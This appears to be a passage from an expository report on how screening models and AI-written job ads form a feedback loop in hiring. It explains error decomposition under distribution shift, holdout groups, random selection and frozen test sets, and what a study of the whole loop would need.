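Once outcomes arrive, the company can work out how much of a change in a model's error comes from the mix of people and how much from a changed link between features and outcomes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the formula. If E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new pools, ℓ is the error, and *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are the average errors for people with given features in each pool, then

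E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀].

The first bracket is the effect of the covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of the changed outcomes.

Suppose the ranker predicts that everyone in the top band will stay and everyone else will leave. Under the old ad, it is wrong about 10% of the low band, 30% of the middle band and 40% of the top band, or 25% of applicants overall. A new ad then draws mostly middle-band applicants, and one in five people in every band wants only a stopgap job. The overall error is now 25.2%, so the company might think nothing has changed. But the new mix alone would have raised the error to 29%. The changed outcomes lowered it by 3.8 points, because more of the people predicted to leave did leave. In the top band, the only one from which the company hires, the error rose from 40% to 52%.

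An average can therefore hide damage to the group that matters, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups whose error has risen sharply. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the link between features and outcomes across two pools only for kinds of people who appear in both. If the new ad brings in the company's first applicants with forklift licences, there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

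The split also can't show whether the ad caused the change in outcomes, which still takes random assignment.

### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to log which message each person saw, which version of the screener scored them, and the score it gave. Oseguera's trial does this with a unique link in each email and with cookies on the firm's site, so that people who return see the same ad. It also records visitors who read the ad and left without applying. Such logs miss anyone who switches devices or hears about the job from a friend. The company must also store data about people it never hired, which raises questions of privacy and consent.

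A company can also keep a small group of districts on a fixed ad. Suppose women's share of applicants rises from 15% to 18% in the districts that keep the old ad and from 15% to 24% where an AI keeps rewriting it. The company can then attribute three points of the rise to outside events and six to the rewriting. This works only if it chose the districts at random.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a close parallel in medicine, a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them become ill, so a model refitted on the resulting records would underestimate the risk. The researchers propose treating a random holdout group without the score and refitting the model only on that group's records.

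The drawback of a holdout group is that the people in it go without a useful score. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimate that the best size for the holdout group is about 10,300, or 2.6%. In their simulations, never updating the score led to steadily worse results as the population changed, and refitting on everyone's records led to even worse results.

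If a model's error is inversely proportional to the number of records, the best size for the holdout group grows only with the square root of the population. An organisation a quarter as large therefore needs a holdout group half as large, which is twice the share of its population. This puts small employers at a disadvantage. If the parcel company kept a tenth of its 600 applicants on the fixed ad, that group would be large enough to track who applies, but it would supply only about four hires a round, too few to track how long hires stay.

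The company also has to update the pay and hours in a fixed message. The message's effect may change too as readers see more AI-written ads beside it, since Del Carpio and Fujiwara found that an ad's effect can depend on the ads around it.

Selecting a few people at random is the most direct way to get outcomes that the screener has not filtered, and the most expensive. At Monedo, 66% of the randomly approved loans went bad, compared with 39% of the normally approved ones, which meant roughly 530 more bad loans than if the lender had approved the same number normally. From the random loans, Kozodoi and colleagues learned that the usual tests had been far too optimistic, which they could not have learned by analyzing only the normally accepted borrowers.

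If the parcel company filled two of its forty jobs at random from all applicants, it could expect about 0.6 fewer stayers a round, since 31% of all applicants would stay, compared with 60% of the top band. This loss is small, but after ten rounds the company would have outcomes for only twenty randomly chosen hires. A company that uses interview results as its outcome can learn faster by interviewing some applicants at random.

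Finally, the company can keep a frozen test set, a sample of past applicants with known outcomes that it never uses for training. If a new ranker scores higher on it than the old one, a change in the pool can't be the reason, because both rankers were tested on the same people. But the set describes applicants from the year the company collected it, so it can hide a decline on newer applicants, as in the earlier example of AI-written letters. Kozodoi and colleagues found that accurately estimating future performance requires test data from the same period as the people to be scored.

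The company therefore needs a recent sample as well as the frozen one. When it replaces the frozen set, it should score the same ranker on the old and new sets so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the ranker.

### What a study of the full loop would need

The designs so far measure single steps of the loop. To measure the whole loop, a study would have to let it run in some districts and break it in others. In the first group, the AI that writes the ads would receive notes on who had stayed, and the company would refit the ranker on its new hires. In the second, the AI would work from the same brief every round, and the ranker would learn only from people who had answered a fixed ad. After several rounds, the difference between the groups would be the effect of the loop.

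An even better design would vary the two updates separately, with some districts updating only the ad, some only the ranker, some both and some neither. In the earlier example with quoted experience, the pool settled when the company updated one figure but diverged when it updated both. Detecting such a pattern in practice requires all four combinations.

The researchers would also need to select some people at random in every district, follow recruits for at least 90 days, and keep a list of everyone they contacted so that they could describe those who did not apply. Each district would have to be a separate labour market, or applicants would see ads meant for other districts.

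By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in retention from 70% to 58% takes about 250 hires from each ad. With four equal groups, 500 hires a round would be enough to test each link separately, but detecting whether the two links reinforce each other by the same 12 points would take about 2,000. The parcel company hires forty, so only a large staffing agency or a platform with many employers could run such a study, and four rounds would take at least a year.

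No published study appears to come close to all of this. These three cover the most ground between them:

| Study | What it randomises | Outcome it follows | Models refitted between rounds | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlan and Zinman | The advertised interest rate and, separately, the rate paid | Repayment | No | Yes |
| Aka and colleagues | The AI interview, or whether recruiters see its report | Final interview | No | Yes |
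| Oseguera | The job ad and, separately, the ad and applicants that recruiters see | Recruiters' ratings and screener scores | No | Not yet |

Oseguera's trial would be the easiest to extend, because it already randomises the ad and records an automated screener's scores. The extension would need a second screener and data on whom the firm hired and how they did, but the firm is keeping its hiring decisions out of the study.
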